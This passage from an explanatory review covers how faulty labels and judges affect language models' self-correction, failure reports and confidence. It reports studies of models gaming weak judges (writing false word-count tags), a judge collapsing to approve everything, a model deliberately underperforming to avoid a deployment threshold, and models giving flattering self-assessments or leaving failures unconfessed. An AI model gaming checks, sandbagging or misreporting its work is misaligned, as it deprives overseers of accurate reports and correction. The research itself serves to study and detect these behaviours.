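Developers can also ask a model to judge each of its answers and reward the ones it approves. If training also changes the judge, the model can earn the maximum reward by replying "yes" whenever it has to verify its work. Such a judge accepts every answer, right or wrong, so FN is 0, FP is 1 and J is 0.

This collapse would be hard to reverse because GRPO learns from reward differences within a group of answers, and there are none once every answer earns a 1. The model's yes-or-no verdicts would then have an AUROC of 0.5. Its output scores might still contain some information about correctness, as they did in Villuri and colleagues' model that answered YES to every logical conclusion, but the reward would no longer train the model to preserve it.

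The argument is inferred from the incentives, not from an experiment. The closest evidence in Gupta and Joshi's review comes from rewards based on a model's certainty about its own answers. When a frozen copy of the model scored the answers, the model being trained began to exploit the scorer after about 100 steps. A scorer that changed along with the model lasted all 150 steps of one study, but this kind of reward collapsed in longer runs elsewhere.

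Separate judges can fail in a similar way. In one experiment on math problems, 5 of 10 training runs collapsed, and most of the wrong outputs that the judge approved were empty. In another study, a verifier without an answer key recognized 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. A judge that catches most errors at the start of training may therefore miss most of them by the end as the model improves, even if the judge hasn't changed.

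A small amount of outside checking can prevent collapse, depending on which problems are checked. In one majority-vote experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but the same number of labels on randomly chosen problems did not.

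## Training on mistakes that are marked as mistakes

Most of the wrong labels described so far present a wrong answer as right. A training example can also include a mistake, mark it as wrong and then correct it, as in "17 + 13 = 40. That's wrong. 17 + 13 = 30." This example has no wrong label, because the mistake is correctly marked. It trains the model to follow a mistake by marking it as wrong and then giving the correct step.

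Flawless solutions can't teach a model what to do after a mistake, because they contain no mistakes. A model trained only on them will probably build on any wrong step it takes. Removing every error from a training set could therefore make a model more accurate but leave it poor at catching the errors it still makes.

### Errors followed by corrections

*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with models trained from scratch on computer-generated grade-school math problems. Each problem describes quantities that depend on one another, and the solution computes one quantity per sentence. The models' most common mistake was to start on a quantity before they had computed the ones it depends on.

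The researchers inserted the same kind of mistake into the training solutions. Before each step, with a fixed probability, they added the start of a sentence about a quantity that could not be computed yet, then a marker meaning "go back". All training sets had the same number of tokens, so those with marked mistakes contained fewer problems.

Those models were still more accurate. With an insertion probability of 50%, they averaged 97.5% across all the tests, compared with 91.8% after error-free training. On the hardest medium-level problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94%. The models rarely made such errors themselves. With an insertion probability of 20%, they went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem. The inserted errors were random, so a correct step usually remained more probable than any particular wrong one, much as in Krestnikov's experiment.

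Ye and colleagues also used a probe to read the internal states of a model trained only on correct solutions. The probe was 99% accurate at predicting whether a quantity was ready to compute. But when the model started computing a quantity too early, the probe detected the mistake only about 60% of the time. The 99% figure covers every quantity in a problem, including many that are easy to classify.

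After error-free training, the model's activations therefore contained some information about mistakes, but the model didn't use it. When the researchers had the model redo steps that a detector flagged as suspicious, accuracy on the hardest medium-level problems rose only from 78% to 80%.

The ability to correct mistakes was also hard to add later. Ye and colleagues took a model trained on correct solutions and fine-tuned a small set of added weights on marked errors. Average accuracy was between 85.2% and 92.9%, depending on the settings, compared with 96.2% for a model trained on the same kind of data from the start. Fine-tuning all the weights worked but took as much data as the original training.

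### The self-correction blind spot

Ordinary chatbots see few marked errors in training. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether they can correct mistakes that they have the knowledge to correct. The benchmark places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and checks whether the model still reaches the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

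A model that recovers from 60% of errors in the user's message and 30% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 50%. Across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%. Some of the errors were as simple as "1 + 1 = 3".

Tsui, who attributes the blind spot to training data, counted words such as "wait" and "however" in several datasets. The median example contained none in the ordinary instruction datasets and 170 in one dataset written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 5,306 examples with corrections reduced its average blind spot from about 90% to 22%. Fewer than 2% of those examples were about mathematics, but the model also improved on math problems, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself.

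Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average without any training, so the models must already have had much of the necessary ability. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) likewise found that presenting a model's claim as someone else's did more to help it flag errors than telling it to distrust itself, though someone has to locate the doubtful claim first.

The 64.5% figure applies to errors that researchers inserted into the models' replies. When Tsui presented the models' own natural mistakes as a user's, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The blind spot explains at least that share of natural mistakes. For the rest, the models may have lacked the knowledge to find the error.

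The benchmark also can't reveal false alarms, because every test item contains an error. A model that rejected every answer and started again could score well. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) measured false alarms as well as detected errors by counting how often a model wrote "Wait" after partial solutions with and without an inserted error. Reinforcement learning raised the rate from 47.1% to 73.7% after errors, and from 19.9% to 25.4% after correct work. Under a standard assumption of normally distributed signals, these rates correspond to a rise in AUROC from about 0.71 to 0.82, so "Wait" became a better sign of a mistake.

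### Inserted errors and natural errors

In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tried to teach self-correction by fine-tuning three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four inserted errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The loss ignored the wrong steps, so the models were not trained to write them.

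These models gained less than five percentage points in multiplication over copies that trained on error-free solutions. In Sudoku, two of the three gained about ten points, and the third gained nothing.

The researchers then cut off solutions just after an error and let the models continue them. Some of the errors came from the same generator as the training errors, and others were natural mistakes by the copies trained on error-free solutions.

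| Model and task | What the model did | Inserted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, Sudoku | Recognized the error | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma, multiplication | Recognized the error | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Recognized the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |

Qwen recognized most natural mistakes in multiplication but corrected only about half of those it recognized. When it failed to correct a mistake, it repeated the original one a quarter of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to check a step without learning to use the result of the check when it recalculates.

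The inserted errors looked realistic. For each model, the researchers took 100 solutions with natural errors and used their generator to draw 10,000 wrong steps at the point where each solution first went wrong. In 95% to 99% of cases, at least one of those steps exactly matched the natural error.

The generated errors differed from the model's natural mistakes in where they occurred. The generator put errors in random places, including many steps that the model could do correctly. When the model rechecks one of those steps, it gets a different result, which reveals the error. Natural mistakes occur at steps the model tends to get wrong, so rechecking often repeats them, as it does when the model has learned a false rule. Wu and colleagues also attribute the failure to this dependence on context, although they did not identify the mechanism. Difficulty of checking does not fully explain the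 failure, because Sudoku moves are easy to check and recognition still collapsed.

Ye and colleagues may have succeeded because they included marked errors throughout training. Their own attempts at light fine-tuning mostly failed too. Tsui's 76% reduction needs to be tested on natural mistakes, since the benchmark uses inserted errors.

Training on a model's own mistakes should avoid the mismatch, but there is little evidence that it helps. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, collected wrong attempts by models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had a stronger model mark the errors, and trained on verified corrections. The models became better at predicting corrections but no better at recovering from errors on new questions. The pilot used only 20 to 25 test questions per model, and the untrained models already recovered 86% to 92% of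 the time, so there was little room to improve.

Recovering from an error is weak evidence of recognizing it, because a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again without identifying what went wrong. In the same study, models given a worked solution to the problem recovered from an error in 74.5% to 88.5% of attempts. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked them whether a partial solution was correct so far, they flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the wrong ones, even with the worked solution provided. Unreadable replies counted as failures.

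*First Try Matters* (2025) reports a similar result. It varied how many training examples contained a reflection that corrected a wrong answer rather than only confirming a right one, and accuracy differed by at most 1.7%. Training on examples with more reflection mainly improved the models' first answers.

### Training a model to judge its own answers

A more direct method is to reward the model for judging its own answers correctly. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models solve math problems and used an automatic checker to label each answer right or wrong. They then showed each model a question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was right, and rewarded the model when its verdict matched the checker's label.

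Each training batch contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Without this balance, a model that answers 90% of questions correctly could earn 90% of the reward by approving every answer.

The researchers trained separate copies only to answer questions. The table shows how often each version correctly judged solutions written by another model.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to answer | Trained to judge |
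|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to answer barely improved checking in the smallest model and made it worse in the 3-billion-parameter model. Answering and checking also developed separately when the smallest model judged its own solutions. In the largest model, however, training to answer improved checking almost as much as training to judge did, so the two skills do not always develop separately.

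These figures measure verdict accuracy, which can rise simply because a model stops favoring one reply, as in Villuri and colleagues' experiment. AUROC would show whether Chen and colleagues' models also became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

The verdicts did become more useful. In the smallest model's copy trained to judge, adding its verdicts on its own answers to a majority vote raised accuracy on a standard math test from 55.2% to 56.4%. The same step lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0% in the copy trained to answer. Training to judge also improved the answers. Across six math benchmarks, the copies trained only to judge were about as accurate as those trained only to answer, and the 7-billion-parameter version used about a quarter as many tokens.

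This method depends on a checker outside the model. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the model's own verdicts to reward its answers. As expected from the incentives, the verdicts became too lenient and inflated the reward unless the researchers stabilized the training.

### When the mark itself is wrong

All of these methods require knowing which answer or step is wrong, and an explanation of why it is wrong also helps. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) gave a model critiques that quoted the wrong sentence and explained the mistake. The quotation helped the model locate the error, while the explanation contributed most to shifting it toward a correction. Without the explanation, this shift was smaller, and a larger model could even shift away from a correction.

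A faulty checker would teach a model the wrong standard for approving answers. A model rewarded for matching the checker does best to approve an answer when its chance of passing exceeds 50%. If the checker's errors depend only on whether the answer is right, the earlier formula for that chance, FP + J · p, gives the lowest probability p of being right at which the model should approve:

p = (0.5 − FP) / J

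The language-model judge in Gupta and Joshi's review accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and had a J of 0.50, so this threshold is about 33%. A model trained on that judge's verdicts would learn to approve answers that are probably wrong. Chen and colleagues did not test their method with faulty verdicts.

Ye and colleagues came close to testing false marks. To create marked errors more easily, they copied the opening of a later step from the same solution, inserted it early and added the "go back" marker. Some of these steps could already be computed at that point, so the marker labeled valid steps as wrong. The table shows average accuracy across the tests. Error-free training gave 91.8%.

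| Insertion probability | All marks true | Some marks false |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.3% | 94.1% |
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| 20% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| 50% | 97.5% | 74.6% |

A few false marks did no harm, and Ye and colleagues think the inserted steps taught the models not to skip ahead. At 50%, true marks gave the best result in the table and partly false marks gave the worst. Accuracy was still only 73.1% when the loss ignored the inserted steps, which suggests that the false marks caused the damage, not imitation of those steps.

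A rough calculation shows why the rate matters so much. The researchers could insert several errors in a row, so an insertion probability r adds about r / (1 − r) inserted steps for each real one. That is one for every four real steps at 20%, and one for every real step at 50%. Suppose that 30% of the inserted steps are actually valid. The share of valid steps followed by "go back" then rises from 7% to 23%, and the model learns to abandon correct work. (The 30% is invented, because the paper does not report the true share.)

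False marks are especially common when developers collect a model's apparent failures, because a right answer looks like a failure if its label is wrong. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, that a share e of the labels are wrong, and that the two kinds of error are independent. The share of apparent failures that are really label errors is:

e · a / (e · a + (1 − e) · (1 − a))

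As a model gets more accurate, a larger share of its recorded mistakes are errors in the labels. With 5% of labels wrong, this share is 32% for a model that is right 90% of the time and 72% for one that is right 98% of the time.

In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) found this problem in an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They audited 100 of its apparent failures and found 45 clear model errors, 37 wrong labels and 18 ambiguous cases. They then trained copies of the model on 12,000 apparent failures with corrective answers. One set was unfiltered, and the other contained only cases where the majority verdict of three language models, which didn't see the label, matched the label.

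On new pairs of questions with human labels, the original model got both answers right 87.4% of the time. Training on filtered failures raised this to 92.4%, while training on unfiltered ones lowered it to 80.8%. Unfiltered training hurt accuracy most on negated questions about objects that were not in the picture, where it fell from 88.0% to 4.0%. With filtering, accuracy on these questions still fell to 65.9%. The model had learned to answer these questions from their wording instead of the image.

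If false marks are frequent and random enough, a model may learn to ignore them. In *REFINER* (2023), a critic model gave feedback on another model's reasoning steps. The second model learned to ignore the feedback when more than 75% of it was random during training. Ignoring the marks limits the harm, but the model also loses the benefit of the accurate ones.

These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how false marks affect a model's confidence in its own mistakes. Qi and Wang did test whether the original model's confidence could identify the wrong labels among its apparent failures. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.76 on the audited cases, which was too low for it to replace the outside judges.

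## What models say about their own failures after flawed training

Training a model with a faulty judge can teach it to give answers that only look correct. Developers could still find out about the failures if the model reports them accurately when asked, but the same training may have made those reports less accurate. One way to keep the reports accurate is to reward them separately from the answers.

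### A separate reward for honest reports

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own failures. After the model answers, a second message asks it for a "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. Another language model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score does not affect the answer's reward. A model that cheats and then admits it keeps the reward for the answer and earns another for the admission.

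OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts and broken instructions. On average, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4% of cases. This rate seems to count all answers, not just failures, so the share of failures that went unreported is higher. For example, if the model had broken its instructions in 25% of its answers, it would have failed to confess in about 18% of those.

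Another experiment trained a model to write texts whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weaker language model that was bad at counting words judged both the text and the confession. The trained model learned to exploit this by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences even when the number was wrong. Its accuracy as scored by the weak judge rose during training, while its true accuracy, as measured by a stronger evaluator, fell.

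The model's confessions improved under the same weak judge. By the end of training, it admitted nearly 100% of its failures to meet the word counts. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that its confessions were also highly accurate when it had followed the instructions, so it had not simply learned to confess every time. In its confession about the chef's letter, the model marked the word-count rule as broken and noted that the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words.

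This is good evidence that a faulty judge can make a model's answers worse without making its reports about them worse. It is weaker evidence that the confession reward was responsible, because the experiment had no comparison run without that reward. Independent evidence is also limited. In a small replication with Qwen3-8B, confessions about word counts became more honest during training. But the confession reward came from a program that counted the words exactly, so it did not test a weak judge of confessions.

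### When honesty pays

Barak and colleagues explain the result by comparing expected rewards. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming problem has a 10% chance of passing the judge's tests and a cheating one has a 50% chance, so cheating has the higher expected reward. In the confession, the model can then deny that it cheated or show how it did. If the judge accepts half of all false denials, admitting the cheating earns more reward on average when the judge accepts more than half of all true admissions. The judge should be able to do this easily, because checking one specific admission takes less skill than finding every flaw in an answer.

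The judge can be poor, as long as it is more likely to accept a true report about a failed answer than a false one. This is the same condition as J > 0 in Rad and colleagues' theory of faulty checkers.

The argument assumes that the model has information that it failed. Suppose instead that, as far as the model can tell, its answer has a probability q of being a failure. Let the judge accept 90% of true reports, 50% of false denials and 30% of false admissions. (The numbers are invented.) The expected rewards are then:

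admitting a failure: 0.9 · q + 0.3 · (1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6 · q

denying a failure: 0.5 · q + 0.9 · (1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.4 · q

A model can expect more reward from admitting a failure than from denying it only if it thinks the chance that it failed is above 60%. A model that deliberately cheated should therefore confess, but one that sees a 40% chance that it made an error does better to deny it. Even when the reward favors honesty, a model that is unsure may leave failures unreported.

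The test results fit this account. OpenAI found that almost all missing confessions came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. In the Qwen replication, having models number every word before confessing removed most of the incorrect reports. Confessions should therefore work best for shortcuts that leave clear evidence in the model's work. A false fact learned from wrong labels leaves no such evidence, so the model would have little basis for reporting it.

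Subtle faults can also reverse the incentive to report them. Suppose a judge overlooks a fault 99% of the time when the report omits it, but misunderstands 5% of true explanations of it. Even a model that has identified the fault then gets more reward, on average, for omitting it than for explaining it.

Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed little because most of its confessions were already accurate. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to list the behavior as a failure instead of expressing uncertainty about it. One test had the opposite result. Its prompts stated that developers would not deploy a model that scored above 50%, and the trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly admit that it did so to stay below the limit.

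Models can also report faults that nobody trained into them. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B reported having four such traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's reports could be true, since ordinary models sometimes invent citations. But because the rates differ so much between models, a developer can't interpret such a report without knowing how often a comparable model gives the same one.

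Models trained to make simple admissions may also make more serious ones. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned models to admit factual mistakes and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The models' replies identified those objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no false alarms and no misses, compared with 0 for a model without this training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises the concern that this method and confessions both change the weights that produce the model's ordinary answers. It instead trains a separate set of added weights for honest reports, and developers switch these weights off while the model answers.

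### Self-descriptions after training on wrong answers

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) compared models trained on right and wrong labels, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to 800 trivia questions. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model harmful in many unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. The researchers then fine-tuned the same models on correct answers to the same questions. They also ran a version with 6,000 coding tasks, using insecure code first and then secure code.

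They measured three things at each stage:

- For harmfulness, another copy of GPT-4.1 scored the worst of ten replies to each of 320 provocative prompts.
- For intentions, the models chose between harmful and harmless options in imagined situations.
- For self-assessment, the models rated themselves on scales such as harmless to harmful and honest to dishonest.

The table gives averages over the three sizes, on a scale where 0 is harmless and 1 is most harmful. The original models averaged 0.07.

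| Most recent training | Harmfulness | Intentions | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The self-assessments rose with harmfulness and fell again after retraining. Across 15 versions of the models, the rank correlation between the two was 0.79.

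After retraining, self-assessments matched behavior much less closely in the smaller trivia models. Harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18 in the largest model but, judging from the published averages, only from about 0.67 to 0.55 in the two smaller ones, whose self-assessments averaged at most 0.21. The scales are not strictly comparable, because the harmfulness score counts only the worst of ten replies. Still, a developer who relied on self-assessments to check whether retraining had worked would have wrongly concluded that the smaller models were mostly harmless.

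Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to describe themselves as harmful. A model that gives harmful replies to many kinds of prompts may also give a harmful-sounding reply to a question about itself, without using any information about its past behavior.

Describing a general tendency is also different from identifying a particular wrong answer. A model could accurately report that half of its trivia answers are wrong without being able to identify them. Vaugrante and colleagues did not ask their models which trivia answers were wrong.

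Even general self-descriptions predict most models' behavior poorly. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict their own behavior on nine tests. For one test, each model predicted how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and how this rate would vary by school subject. The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they had the exact test questions.

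When the models had the exact questions, asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked about as well as asking them about themselves, with a correlation of 0.28. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. When the models had only a description, they gave rates of harmful behavior 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

These results are compatible with those of Vaugrante and colleagues, whose training on wrong trivia answers changed the models so much that even a crude self-description could reflect it. Blandfort and Pawar asked about smaller differences between situations. Generic beliefs about AI assistants predicted those differences at least as well as the models' answers about themselves did.

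### Taking back a wrong answer

Users rarely ask a model to confess its mistakes, so it also matters whether the model corrects itself unprompted. Yang and Jia (2025) call this behavior retraction and studied it in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* They asked questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and kept only the wrong answers that conflicted with the model's answers to separate questions. For example, a model might answer "Hillary Clinton" but say "Chicago" when asked separately where Clinton was born.

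The models retracted at most 26% of their wrong answers when they continued writing after them. At least 77% of their retractions were justified. As in Tsui's work on the self-correction blind spot, the models often had the information needed to correct a mistake but did not use it.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a probe on right and wrong answers to other questions. On the test questions, the probe was better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was right. Yang and Jia call what the probe measures the model's "momentary belief". At the moment of answering, the model's activations often resembled those for right answers, even though its replies to separate questions implied the answer was wrong.

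The researchers changed this internal signal by shifting the activations at an answer's last token along the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Shifting them toward "wrong" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, and shifting them toward "right" almost eliminated retractions.

Part of the effect came from what the model wrote after its answer. On one set of questions, Llama stopped writing right after 74% of its answers. After a shift toward "wrong", it almost never stopped there and often added details, such as a birthplace, that could expose the error. Adding the word "is" after the answer raised the share of wrong answers it retracted from 26% to 57% on that set, but did not help on another set.

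Shifting every answer toward "wrong" makes a model retract right answers too, so it does not make the model better at recognizing mistakes. Yang and Jia got a more useful result by shifting only the answers that a separate probe classified as wrong. Llama then retracted 74% of its wrong answers, and 81% of the answers it retracted were wrong.

They also fine-tuned Llama to write "is the correct answer" after right answers and "is not the correct answer" after wrong ones. The table shows the results on new questions. Its last column can be calculated from the published figures because each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

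| Questions | Version of Llama | Wrong answers retracted | Right answers retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who meet two conditions | Original | 26% | 3% |
| People who meet two conditions | Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% |
| Children of named parents | Original | 15% | 4% |
| Children of named parents | Fine-tuned | 90% | 10% |

The fine-tuned model also retracted more right answers, but the gap between its retraction rates for wrong and right answers grew from 23 to 61 points on one set and from 10 to 80 points on the other. So it had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more willing to retract. The original probe also predicted correctness better after fine-tuning, which suggests that training changed the model's internal signal as well as its wording.

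Yang and Jia conclude that accurate correctness labels are important for this kind of training, but they did not test inaccurate ones. If the labels marked a wrong answer as correct, the same method would probably teach the model to stand by that answer.

### Confidence trained on a record of successes and failures

Developers can also use correctness labels to train a model's confidence directly. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, researchers trained ten models to predict, before answering, the probability they would assign to the correct option. On topics outside the training set, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73.

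In that comparison, the untrained models stated their confidence as a number in text, whereas the researchers read the trained models' confidence with a probe. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the probe. Fitting a probe to the untrained models would show how much the rest of the training added.

The trained confidence tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data. On more distant questions, it was closer to the consistency of the model's answers:

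consistency = 1 − H / log K

Here K is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. Its consistency is 0.88 whether that option is right or wrong.

On medical questions from new specialties, one model's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted a success rate below the 25% expected from guessing, and it gave high confidence to many questions that it reliably got wrong, which is the kind of mistake that consistent label errors tend to produce.

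In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used the consistency of a model's answers to train it to report its confidence. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many matched the most common one. They then calculated how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to state that rate as its confidence. For example, if unanimous answers were right 80% of the time, the model would learn to state about 80% confidence in them.

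On grade-school math problems, this training raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence from 0.53 to 0.76 and cut its ECE from 0.75 to 0.04. The gains were smaller in fields outside the training data. On the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18.

The researchers also added small random amounts to the confidence targets, because ten samples allow only 11 levels of agreement. This jitter had little effect on performance. Average AUROC was 0.76 with jitter and 0.77 without it, and ECE was 0.04 with jitter and 0.05 without it. Jitter mainly increased the number of different confidence values the model used, from 12 to 81 on trivia questions.

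Wrong correctness labels could still harm confidence training. The researchers set the targets using the true answers before changing them, and small random changes largely cancel out over many examples. With a faulty answer key, the targets would be wrong from the start. If unanimous answers were right 80% of the time but the key marked a tenth of the right ones wrong, the target would fall to 72%, and more data would not correct it.

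When Steyvers and colleagues trained the model to state its consistency directly, without the answer key, average ECE was 0.27 higher than with the key, but AUROC barely changed. Since the key was necessary for calibration but added almost nothing to ranking, random errors in it would probably harm this method's calibration more than its ranking. Errors concentrated among the most consistent answers could still damage the ranking by giving those answers lower targets than less consistent ones.

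### Self-knowledge or knowledge of hard questions

A model that predicts its own success may be introspecting, which means using information about its internal state, or it may be using general knowledge of which questions are hard. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, tried to separate the two by training models to predict each other's success. Given only the questions from a broad academic exam, Llama 3.1 predicted its own success with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen2.5, a model of similar size, predicted Llama's with 69.0%.

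When the predictors could also see the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models' work, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to Qwen's greater knowledge of the subjects. They then trained a single predictor on the records of eight models, and it judged Llama's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a predictor trained only on Llama's record. The wording of an answer and the predictor's own knowledge both helped, but the name of the model that wrote the answer did not.

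These results support Moran and Whiting's view that a model's confidence mostly reflects how hard a question is for models in general. Self-knowledge may add so little on such exams because models largely find the same subjects hard. Among the models Blandfort and Pawar tested, only about 4% of the predictable variation in accuracy was specific to one model.

But equal performance doesn't rule out introspection. A model could use its own uncertainty to predict its success and still do no better than an outside predictor, if both are uncertain about the same questions. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* offers some evidence of this. Confidence still tracked consistency when the researchers read confidence from the middle of the network, before the model had computed its final answer probabilities. They describe this as a first-person signal, but compare the way confidence tracks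 accuracy on familiar topics to an outside observer learning from a model's record.

Barak and colleagues note that a model writing a confession can draw on its activations from when it answered, which an outside judge can't do. They have not yet tested whether models report more accurately on their own answers than on other models' answers.

None of these studies made that comparison after flawed training, where it would be more revealing because a model trained on wrong labels makes mistakes that other models don't. An outside predictor that relies on how hard questions are in general should miss many of those mistakes, while the model's own consistency might expose the ones where its answers to the same question disagree.

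Such a test would also need a fresh record of the model's successes and failures. When Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behavior, the models became better at predicting the recorded behavior, but the training also changed how they behaved, so their predictions partly described their behavior before the training. A predictor trained before a developer corrects a model's labels could likewise keep flagging mistakes the model no longer makes.

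## Whether cleaning the labels improves self-knowledge

Developers can correct wrong labels in three places: the training data, the examples used to fit a temperature, and the test set. Only the training labels affect what a model learns. Correcting the labels used to fit the temperature changes how confident the finished model is, with little effect on how it ranks its answers. Correcting the test labels doesn't change the model, but it can shift the measured calibration by several points. A study that corrects all three at once may therefore report an improvement that comes partly or entirely from the change in scoring.

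### Wrong test labels distort the score

Take a group of answers with true accuracy A, and suppose that a share e of the test labels is wrong at random. With K classes, the accuracy that the test reports is:

measured accuracy = A · (1 − e) + (1 − A) · e / (K − 1)

The second term counts wrong answers that happen to match a wrong label. With many classes, this term is close to zero, which leaves A(1 − e). If 6% of the labels are wrong, a perfectly calibrated model that gives 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time scores only 0.95 × 0.94, or 89.3%, so it looks overconfident by almost 6 points.

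The same formula gave the confidence of a classifier trained on labels with random errors, so the two distortions can cancel. The table applies to a model that has learned the frequencies of its training labels without memorizing the individual labels.

| Training labels | Test labels | Confidence | Measured accuracy | Apparent overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% wrong | 6% wrong | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0 |
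| Clean | 6% wrong | 0.950 | 0.893 | +5.7 |
| 6% wrong | Clean | 0.893 | 0.950 | −5.7 |
| Clean | Clean | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 |

A developer who cleaned only the training labels would see the results change from the first row to the second and conclude that cleaning had damaged calibration, although the model is now perfectly calibrated.

Label errors can lower measured discrimination even more. Suppose a model with 90% accuracy has a true AUROC of 0.85. Of every 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and an answer key with 6% errors marks another 54 right answers as wrong. Confidence can't separate those 54 from the other right answers, so the measured AUROC drops to about 0.73. For a model with 98% accuracy, it drops to 0.59, because about 59 of the 79 recorded mistakes are errors in the key. Cleaning the key would then raise the measured AUROC from 0.59 to 0.85 with no change in the model. Real label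 errors tend to fall on ambiguous examples, where confidence is lower, so the drop should be smaller in practice.

The 6% figure is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten widely used test sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) flagged an ImageNet label when neither of two strong classifiers predicted it. A different pair of classifiers, combined, scored 90.1% on the original labels and 96.3% on the cleaned ones.

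Part of that gain may not come from better labels. When annotators checked images that only this method had flagged, they judged about two-thirds of the labels to be wrong. The flagging models had probably misclassified the other images. If cleaning removes such images, it makes the test easier for any model with similar weaknesses.

Hao and colleagues also audited MMLU, which many of the calibration studies use. They had two language models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, flag suspicious answers, and checked the flags against GPT-4o's answers. Flags were more often correct when the models were more confident. But a misconception common to all three models would look like an error in the answer key, so this audit can't replace human checking.

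Wrong test labels can distort measurements of calibration more for small groups than for large ones. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) kept trained models fixed, flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random, and computed calibration error separately for demographic groups, such as men and women. In an income-prediction task, flipping 10% of the labels changed the calibration error by at least a fifth of its original value. On every dataset, calibration error changed more for the smallest group than for the largest, so an audit that uses wrong labels could find a disparity that the model doesn't have.

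### Correcting for a known error rate

If the error rate is known, the formula for measured accuracy can run backwards:

A = (measured accuracy − e / (K − 1)) / (1 − e · K / (K − 1))

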